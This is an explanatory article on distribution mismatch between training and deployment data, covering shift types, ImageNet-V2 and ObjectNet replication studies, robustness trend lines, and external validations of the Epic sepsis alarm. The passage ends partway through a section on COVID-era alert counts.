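# Distribution Mismatch Between Training and Deployment in Classifiers, Forecasting Models and Generative Models

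## What distribution mismatch is

Distribution mismatch is a difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data the model receives in use. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers also call it distribution shift or dataset shift. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela et al., 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam may have changed.

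The training distribution, P, is the distribution from which the training examples are drawn. The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of the inputs the model receives in use and their correct outputs. Each specifies how often every pair (x, y) occurs, where x is an input and y is its correct output. Distribution mismatch is any difference between P and Q.

### Why a test score can stop describing a model

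Developers normally hold back part of their data, train on the rest, and score the finished model on the part they held back. To see what this score measures, let f(x) be the model's output for input x, and let L(f(x), y) be the loss, a number for how bad that output is when the correct one is y. The simplest loss counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error under each distribution is the average loss over all pairs, with each pair weighted by its frequency:

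Err(P) = Σ P(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

Err(Q) = Σ Q(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

The held-back examples come from P, so the average loss on them approaches Err(P) as their number grows. That average also estimates the error in deployment, Err(Q), if Q equals P. Otherwise, Err(P) and Err(Q) weight the same losses differently and may not be equal, and more test examples from P only make the estimate of Err(P) more precise. Training has the same weakness. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual procedure looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, which leads to a low error in deployment only if those examples represent the data the model will receive.

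If easy cases become more common after release, a model will do better than it did on its test. But it can also do almost arbitrarily worse. In an extreme example from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a classifier is trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs, and then the two labels are swapped. The photographs stay the same. A classifier with a 2% error on its test would now have a 98% error, and nobody could discover this from the new photographs without their labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, conclude that correcting a model for new, unlabelled data is impossible without some assumption about what P and Q have in common. Researchers therefore classify mismatches mostly by what stays the same.

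### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

In the first equation, P(x) is the frequency of each input and P(y | x) is the probability of each output given that input. In the second, P(y) is the frequency of each output and P(x | y) is the probability of each input given that output. Both equations always hold, but they become useful when only one factor changes.

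Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct output for a given input the same, so that Q(x, y) = Q(x) · P(y | x). ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.) Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of a model that predicts a person's five-year risk of lung cancer from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but does not change the risk for a person with given habits.

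Under covariate shift, a classifier's average error on any given input stays the same, and only how often each input occurs changes. Suppose an image classifier errs on 2% of daytime photographs and 30% of night-time ones. If 95% of the test photographs were taken in daytime, the test error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If half the photographs in deployment were taken at night, the error rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

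Storkey argues that covariate shift does not call for a different model if the current one has P(y | x) right, because it gives the right prediction for each input however the inputs are distributed. A model that is too simple may need to change. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve follows it best where the training inputs are dense, so if the deployment inputs lie elsewhere, a different line would fit them better. In such cases, importance weighting can help by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the deployment inputs.

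Label shift turns the assumption around: the frequencies of the classes change while the inputs typical of each class stay the same, so that Q(x, y) = Q(y) · P(x | y). Lipton and colleagues imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector in August on the previous year's chest X-rays, of which 0.1% show pneumonia, and finds in January that the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks on an X-ray as it did before, but more people have it. The consequence for an individual prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

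Q(y | x) = P(y | x) · [Q(y) / P(y)] · [P(x) / Q(x)]

A patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than in August, because the ratio Q(y) / P(y) for pneumonia has gone up.

In concept drift, also called concept shift, the correct output for a given input changes, usually over time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A language model trained before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain, but the correct answer has since become Inter Miami. The correct output can also vary by place. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of names for soft drinks, which differ across the United States.

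Concept drift is usually defined formally as a change in P(y | x), but this is slightly too broad because it also covers the cough example. It seems better to reserve the term for changes that class frequencies alone cannot explain. In label shift, one ratio per class explains the whole change, so a developer who knows the ratios can correct every prediction. That correction doesn't work for Messi's transfer, where somebody has to supply the new fact.

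The choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift often depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Lipton and colleagues, following earlier work by Schölkopf and others, connect covariate shift with predicting effects from causes (cancer from smoking habits) and label shift with predicting causes from effects (disease from symptoms). Both assumptions can hold at once, for instance when the input fully determines the label. In practice, several factors often change together, and each of the three names then describes part of the mismatch.

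### Rare inputs and missing inputs

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives nonzero probability. In the photograph example, night scenes were rare in training but present, so the developers could have measured the 30% error and calculated the 16% in advance. If the training and test data had contained no night scenes, the developers could not have measured that error. A model's behavior on inputs outside the training support depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

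Methods that correct for changed frequencies use the ratio Q(x) / P(x), which is infinite where P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not. They therefore need P(x) to be above zero wherever Q(x) is. Lipton and colleagues set the same condition for classes, requiring that every class that occurs in deployment also occur in training. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will mislabel a fox, because "cat" and "dog" are the only labels it can give.

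Two anecdotes from Dive into Deep Learning show how easily developers miss such a gap. In the first, a face detector did well on all the benchmarks but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame, because the training set had none. In the second, a start-up was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for the healthy comparison group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. The data largely lacked healthy older men, whom the test would need to identify as free of the disease. Dive into Deep Learning, some of whose authors advised the company, says the usual corrections were unlikely to fix the problem.

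The edge of the support is hard to locate in practice, because a finite sample cannot show where P falls to zero. Exact repeats don't help, since almost every photograph differs from all earlier ones in at least a few pixels. People therefore call an input in-distribution or out-of-distribution based on whether it resembles the training data in some respect, such as lighting, language or the patient's age. The label is ambiguous unless they specify which respect they mean, since a photograph with ordinary lighting can show a subject that never appears in the training data.

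### Inputs and outputs for different kinds of model

For a classifier, x is an image or a patient record, and y is a class from a fixed list. For a forecasting model, x is a set of measurements up to the present, and y is a later value that is eventually observed. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from time of use, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Some of this change is covariate shift (hotter days) and some is concept drift (an equally hot day now draws a different load from the grid).

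Text and image generators fit the scheme less neatly. Yang and colleagues describe a language model as a function from text to text, and an image generator usually turns a written instruction into a picture. Here x is the prompt and y is an acceptable response. There may be thousands of acceptable responses, so P(y | x) spreads over many good answers, and the loss is often a person's judgement of quality. Most language models are first trained on a narrower task, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) after a stretch of existing text. A user's prompt may look quite unlike those stretches of text.

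For an agent, a model that acts in several steps, x is the instruction together with everything the agent has observed so far, and y is a suitable next action. The agent's earlier actions affect its later inputs, so Q depends on the model itself. The same can happen with a simple classifier when people act on its output. In a hypothetical example from Dive into Deep Learning, a lender finds that applicants who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than those who wear sneakers, and starts to lend on that basis. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, although they are no more creditworthy than before.

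### A screening classifier at two prevalences

Label shift alone can do a good deal of damage, and a small calculation shows how. A screening classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90% of the people who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of those who do not. Half the people in its training and test data are sick. In deployment the prevalence, the share of people with the disease, is 5%. For 1,000 people in each setting the counts are:

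| | Prevalence 50% (P) | Prevalence 5% (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms (90% of the sick) | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy people | 500 | 950 |
| False alarms (10% of the healthy) | 50 | 95 |
| All alarms | 500 | 140 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 450 / 500 = 90% | 45 / 140 ≈ 32% |

Two in three alarms are now false because there are more healthy people to set them off. The classifier still treats each sick and each healthy person exactly as before. Its sensitivity and specificity stay the same because its output depends on the true class only through the input. As Lipton and colleagues prove, if the inputs typical of each class don't change, the rates of alarm within each class don't change either.

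Overall accuracy does not show this. The classifier labels 900 of the 1,000 people correctly in both columns (450 + 450 in the first, 45 + 855 in the second). A useless device that never raised an alarm would label 950 people correctly in deployment.

The classifier in the example also loses calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities no longer match observed frequencies. Suppose it gives each person it flags a 90% probability of being sick. This is correct at the training prevalence of 50%, but at 5% prevalence only 32% of the flagged people are sick. The correction is simple when both prevalences are known. Storkey recommends reweighting the stated probabilities to undo the bias in the class frequencies, then rescaling them to add up to one. The weight for "sick" is 5/50 = 0.1 and the weight for "healthy" is 95/50 = 1.9, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.09 and 0.19, and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.19)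 ≈ 32%.

A training set can end up half sick because, when one class is rare, developers often discard examples of the common class until the two are equal. Storkey describes this as dataset shift by design. He adds that practitioners fairly often fail to correct for it afterwards, sometimes through naivety and sometimes because the uncorrected classifier seems to perform better. Skipping the correction may be defensible if a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, but then the trade-off between the two errors depends on how someone happened to balance the data.

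The calculation optimistically assumes that sick people in deployment look like sick people in training. If the training cases came from hospital wards and the screening programme reaches people with early disease, sensitivity may also drop, and then label shift no longer describes the whole mismatch.

### Where the terms come from

Economists worked earlier on a related problem, sample selection bias, which arises when the process that picks the sample depends on the quantity under study. Storkey credits James Heckman with the first solution, in 1974. The standard reference for covariate shift is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He considered designed experiments and surveys in which the observed covariate is distributed differently than in the whole population. He showed that, with large samples, weighting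 each observation by the ratio of the two densities is best if the model is misspecified, and unweighted fitting is best if the model is correct. The work was under way by December 1997, the date of a version of the accompanying software on Kyoto University's *LSIC HOME PAGE*.

The volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues grew out of a 2006 workshop and gave "dataset shift" its general meaning, a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Storkey's chapter distinguished six kinds, including covariate shift and what he called prior probability shift. The latter is also called label shift, and *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives "target shift" as a third name.

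The types of shift are still defined differently in later papers. Yang and colleagues apply the division into covariate, label and concept shift to language and image models almost unchanged. Tamang and colleagues use only two categories, covariate shift and "concept" or "semantic" shift, and the second includes classes that first appear after training. The fox among the cats and dogs is therefore a concept shift in their survey, while for Lipton and colleagues it would violate the condition that the training data cover every class.

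## Image classifiers tested on newly collected photographs

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Each photograph in the standard test belongs to one of 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" or "throne". A classifier's usual score is its top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which its first guess is right. By 2018 the best scores were close to 83%. The training and test photographs came from the same collection effort, so these scores did not measure how well the classifiers would do on photographs that somebody else had collected.

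### Rebuilding the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure used to build ImageNet as closely as they could. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, as the makers of ImageNet had done, and considered only photographs uploaded in a similar period. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photographs with the definition of a class and selected the ones that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. A low selection frequency suggests that the label is wrong or the object is hard to make out.

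The grids also contained photographs from the original test set, so the team could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each original class and match it in the new set. If 30% of the original photographs in a class had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, three of the ten new ones had to come from that range. The team removed mislabelled photographs by hand, and the resulting test set, called ImageNet-V2, contains 10,000 photographs.

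Every classifier was less accurate on the newly collected photographs, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed. The classifier in first place moved to third and the one in fourth moved to first, but ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th.

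Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, because with 10,000 photographs the 95% confidence interval is at most about ±1 point. A more common suspicion was overfitting to the test set, since researchers had spent years choosing between models by their scores on the same photographs. Later models had gone through more of this selection, so their gains should have shrunk on new photographs. Recht and colleagues found slightly larger gains instead. Their fitted line is

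new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. They concede that overfitting could still have cost every model about the same amount, which would not show up in the slope.

That left a difference between the two distributions. To see how much the choice of photographs mattered, the team drew two more test sets from the same candidates:

| How the team chose ten photographs per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
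|---|---|---|
| Matching the original distribution (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. The first row is odd because the original test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same measurement, so ImageNet-V2 should have been about as easy.

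### A bias in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained most of this puzzle. An estimate from ten annotators is noisy, and the same estimate corresponds, on average, to different true values in different collections.

Consider a made-up case with only two kinds of photograph: clear ones, which 90% of all annotators would select, and unclear ones, which 50% would select. Suppose 80% of ImageNet's photographs are clear, because its makers had already filtered out doubtful ones, but only 30% of the new Flickr candidates are. Now seven out of ten annotators select a photograph. The chance of exactly seven is about 5.7% for a clear photograph and 11.7% for an unclear one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the photograph is clear is

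- for an ImageNet photograph, 0.8 × 5.7 / (0.8 × 5.7 + 0.2 × 11.7) ≈ 66%
- for a Flickr candidate, 0.3 × 5.7 / (0.3 × 5.7 + 0.7 × 11.7) ≈ 17%

The true selection frequencies therefore average about 76% in the first group and 57% in the second, although every photograph in both groups has a reading of 70%. Each reading is an unbiased estimate of its photograph's true frequency, but matching photographs by their readings still selects less clear ones for the new test set.

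Researchers cannot detect the problem from the same readings they used for the matching. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. Those ten flips cannot distinguish the kept coins from two-headed ones, so telling them apart requires new flips.

In Engstrom and colleagues' simplified model, using more annotators per photograph reduces the bias but never removes it. After matching with n annotators per photograph, a share n / (n + α + β) of the new set follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered Flickr pool, where α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in that pool. With α = β = 2, the share that follows the unfiltered pool is 4/14 ≈ 29% for ten annotators and 4/44 ≈ 9% for forty.

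Engstrom and colleagues then measured selection frequencies again, using 40 annotators per photograph and mixing both test sets in the same grids. The original photographs now averaged 85.2% and ImageNet-V2 averaged 80.7%, reversing their earlier order. Both figures were higher than before, perhaps because the team screened its annotators. The data of Recht and colleagues also contain signs of the bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators per photograph instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

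Finally, Engstrom and colleagues estimated what the gap would have been with properly matched photographs. Reweighting ImageNet-V2 by the new readings cut the average gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Some noise remains even with 40 annotators, so the team also tried two corrections. The jackknife, a standard method, gave a gap of 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5. The team suspects that differences between individual annotators, which it did not model, would explain some of the remaining gap.

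The classifiers still lost nearly 12 points on correctly labelled photographs, but about 8 of those came from the new set having a larger share of photographs that people also found doubtful. This is close to covariate shift, because the labels are right in both sets, every class is equally common in both, and the new set has more hard inputs. The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting. It lowers the slope of the line to 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer clearly gain more on the new photographs than on the old ones.

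### Changing background, rotation and viewpoint on purpose

Recht and colleagues tried to match the way the original photographs were collected, whereas Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to avoid photographers' usual choices. People who post pictures online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong, and a classifier can come to depend on that orientation, viewpoint and setting.

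Paid Mechanical Turk workers photographed objects in their own homes. An app named an object without showing a picture of it, then randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An outline on the phone's screen showed how to hold the object. The researchers received 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000. These cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

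On those shared classes, six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the photographs' random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. In some ways the photographs should have been easier, since most objects are centred and largely unobstructed.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, reports that accuracy on ObjectNet rises by about 20 to 30 points if the classifier receives only the part of the picture that contains the object. Clutter in people's homes, which the design did not control, therefore seems to cause a good part of the drop. A drop of at least 15 points remains, well above the corrected gap for ImageNet-V2. ObjectNet also covers only household objects that a worker can safely pick up and turn, so its results may not apply to other categories, such as animals or vehicles.

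### Accuracy on the line

Stable rankings like the one on ImageNet-V2 turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models on several pairs of distributions. For each model they plotted accuracy on new data from the training distribution (in-distribution accuracy) against accuracy on the shifted data (out-of-distribution accuracy). The points often lay almost exactly on a line, usually well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

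The line fits best on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy to the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2. On this scale, the line accounts for 99.6% of the variation between 219 models on ImageNet-V2. It accounts for 98.4% on satellite images, where the models were trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested on the worst-performing region in pictures from 2016 to 2018. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fall on the same line as neural networks. More training data of the same kind, longer training and different settings move a model along the line but not off it.

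Older theory does not predict this. It limits the difference between the two accuracies by a measure of distance between P and Q, so if P and Q are far apart, almost any pair of accuracies is possible. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model that does give a line. Each photograph has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

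Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. A second test set has its own μ and σ but the classifier keeps its s, so each of the two transformed accuracies is a linear function of the other. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation.

Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers and two classes that each form a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. The shift moves the centres of the clouds partly in a random direction and may also widen the clouds. Their proof requires that the classifier does not depend on that direction. A model whose training data contained some information about the shift could therefore be above the line.

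### Effective robustness

If accuracy on shifted data mostly follows from ordinary accuracy, a model can score higher on ImageNet-V2 without handling the shift any better. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures effective robustness, a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the trend line across models predicts from its ordinary accuracy.

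A hypothetical classifier A scores 75% on the original test set and 66% on ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues' line gives 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 ≈ 63% for ImageNet-V2, so A's effective robustness is about 3 points. A second hypothetical classifier, B, scores 80% on the original test set and 68.6% on ImageNet-V2, exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is zero. A user would still prefer B because it gets more of the new photographs right. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the shifted data that a technique brings about.

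"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a technique meant to improve robustness. Most of these techniques gave little or no effective robustness (accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on the original test set predicts) on unmodified photographs, even when they worked well against artificial noise or blur. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small deliberate changes to pixels, shows why effective robustness and accuracy on shifted data both matter. In a test on neighbouring video frames, it raised effective robustness by 6.7 points on average, but the resulting models were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ordinary ones.

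The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes lay 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images lay 1.5 points above it. Another, trained on 300 million images, lay 0.2 points below it, so size alone was evidently not enough to produce a gain.

### What broader training data changed

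When tested on variants of ImageNet, OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, exceeded the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score by much more than earlier classifiers had. It learned from captioned images on the web, and it classifies a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class, so it needs no training on ImageNet. It differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might have made it more robust.

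*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports experiments that varied these possible causes separately, which makes them better evidence than a comparison of finished models. The experiments ruled out three explanations for the large gains: the number of training images, the use of language and the contrastive loss (the training objective, which rewards matching each image to its own caption). Replacing captioned ImageNet photographs with photographs from YFCC, a large and less curated collection from Flickr, changed robustness substantially.

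Broad training data does not help on every test. Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models only slightly above the line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on the new one when the new test was a reproduction of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images. They also fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet for other tasks. When recognising animals in pictures from camera traps (automatic cameras used in wildlife research), these models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. On satellite images, they were further up the same line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with a new camera trap but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. They also mention concurrent work in which fine-tuning gradually removed a pretrained model's effective robustness (its accuracy above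 the line), a loss that some later methods try to prevent.

A model trained on broad data seems to do better on new photographs largely because fewer of them are unfamiliar to it, not because it has become better at handling unfamiliar ones. This distinction may not matter in practice, but it makes "out-of-distribution" hard to apply to a model trained on much of the web. ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet have been public since 2019, so a current vision-language model may have seen the test photographs during training. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this and put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that people can search for copies in training sets. Testers must remove the border before evaluating a model.

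### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues report several exceptions. The most serious is Camelyon17, in which classifiers must find tumour tissue in microscope images and are tested on images from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and scan their samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

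The linear trend also weakens when CIFAR-10 images are altered with random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. The line then explains only 44% of the variation between models, compared with 93% when the noise has the same correlations between pixels as the images. This fits the theory of Miller and colleagues, in which the line holds if the shift rescales the variation in the data without changing its shape, a condition nobody can check in advance for an unknown hospital.

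Across models, accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on new data can even be negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the correct answer, can be enough to cause this. Shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer only in the training data, can also cause it. Choosing the model with the best test score would then mean choosing a bad one for deployment.

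*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a version of a simple demonstration that uses handwritten digits, with colour as a shortcut for predicting the label. Colour correlates with the label in two groups of images, and the correlation is reversed in a third. The standard methods tested did well on the first two groups and poorly on the third. Adding another group with the usual correlation did not help much, but adding one with the reversed correlation brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. Broader data therefore help only if they vary the feature that will change. Likewise, a new test set in which the shortcut still works will not show that a model relies on it.

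Even a line that fits well has limited use for someone about to deploy a classifier, because fitting it requires labelled examples from the deployment distribution. (*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a way to estimate accuracy there from how often models agree with one another.) O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, complain that biologists often skip this step and assume that a benchmark score will hold for their own data. In their starkest example, a network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap pictures from 18 American studies was about 97% accurate on images like its training images, but as little as 36% accurate on other datasets from the same region.

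O'Shea-Wheller and Murray call most, if not all, current measures of transferability severely misleading outside tightly constrained settings. Their article is an opinion piece with selected examples, and the 36% is a worst case. In the camera-trap test of Miller and colleagues, accuracy at familiar cameras explained 88% of the variation in accuracy at new ones for pretrained models, but only 54% for models trained from scratch. A benchmark can therefore be a fair guide to which classifier to try first without reliably predicting its accuracy at a particular site. To measure that accuracy, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend running the model on labelled images from the site, and they want authors to link to online tools that let readers do so before adopting a model.

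## A sepsis alarm and X-ray classifiers in new hospitals

Hospitals often use clinical models trained on data from other hospitals, where the patients, equipment and habits are different. A well-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for sepsis, which is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of American hospitals, released the alarm in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

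The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression. It multiplied each input from the patient's electronic record by a fixed weight, added up the results and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it updated every 15 to 20 minutes. The inputs included antibiotics the patient had received, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model was trained on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The training data did not include patients from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Each hospital chose the score at which the alarm fired. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine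 chose 6.

### The Michigan validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the alarm's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays (7%).

The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

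At the threshold of 6, the alarm fired in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its precision, the share of flagged stays that involved sepsis, was 843 / 6,971 ≈ 12%. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alarm would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports from the same validation that evaluating patients every time the score passed 6, to find sepsis developing within the next four hours, would have taken 109 evaluations per case.

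Some of these alarms flagged sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. The alarm identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is 7% of all sepsis cases, and it missed 67% of cases entirely.

### Different patients and a different definition

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's could come from differences between their patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model's first version at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a spread as wide as that gap.

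A model's AUC depends on which patients it ranks. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026) tested a later version of the alarm at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The AUC was 0.92 among emergency patients who went home and 0.75 among those admitted. Emergency departments see many people with minor complaints, and almost any score will rank them below a patient with sepsis. Admitted patients are all fairly ill, so those with sepsis are harder to distinguish. A hospital that counts many short emergency visits can therefore report a higher AUC than one that counts only admissions, even if both use the same model and provide equally good care.

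Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, an author of the 2021 validation, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition.

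Dutta and colleagues measured how much a definition can matter by scoring the same predictions for the same 198,494 encounters in three ways:

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Cases found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

The model was trained to predict Sepsis-3, yet it ranked patients most accurately when sepsis was defined by SEP-1. The spread of 0.09 is large enough to matter, but it can't simply be subtracted from the gap at Michigan because it comes from a newer model at other hospitals. Changing the definition of sepsis is a form of concept drift, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

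### Inputs that record clinicians' suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture to look for bacteria, a test for lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) and often antibiotics. A model that uses these orders from the electronic record can raise a patient's score just after the doctor has acted. It will look accurate because doctors are often right, but the alarm comes too late to help. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

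To test for it, they moved the cut-off time for the scores they counted in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay they used the highest score before the cut-off, because that score determines whether the alarm would have fired by then.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
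| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last cut-off, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any patient in the hospital. The choice of cut-off matters a lot because in 85% of the sepsis stays, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria. The first two rows also show that, with the same model, patients and definition, changing the timing of the scores can change the AUC by more than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

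The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 may also reflect that the record contains less information early in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the last cut-off and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so the lack of early information probably explains much of the Epic model's drop. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.06 more, which is a rough measure of how much it depended on the orders. The test covered one medical centre, and an order is only a proxy for suspicion, since doctors also order lactate tests and fluids for other reasons.

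The mismatch here is between two stages of a patient's care in the same hospital. A sepsis alarm is most useful before anyone has begun to treat the patient, so a test that includes later records mostly measures something other than the alarm's usefulness. Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that evaluators need to consider when in the clinical workflow they test a model.

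### More alarms from fewer patients

In spring 2020, COVID-19 changed the mix of patients at many hospitals at once. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alarm's alerts in four health systems during two weeks, one three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and the other three weeks after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

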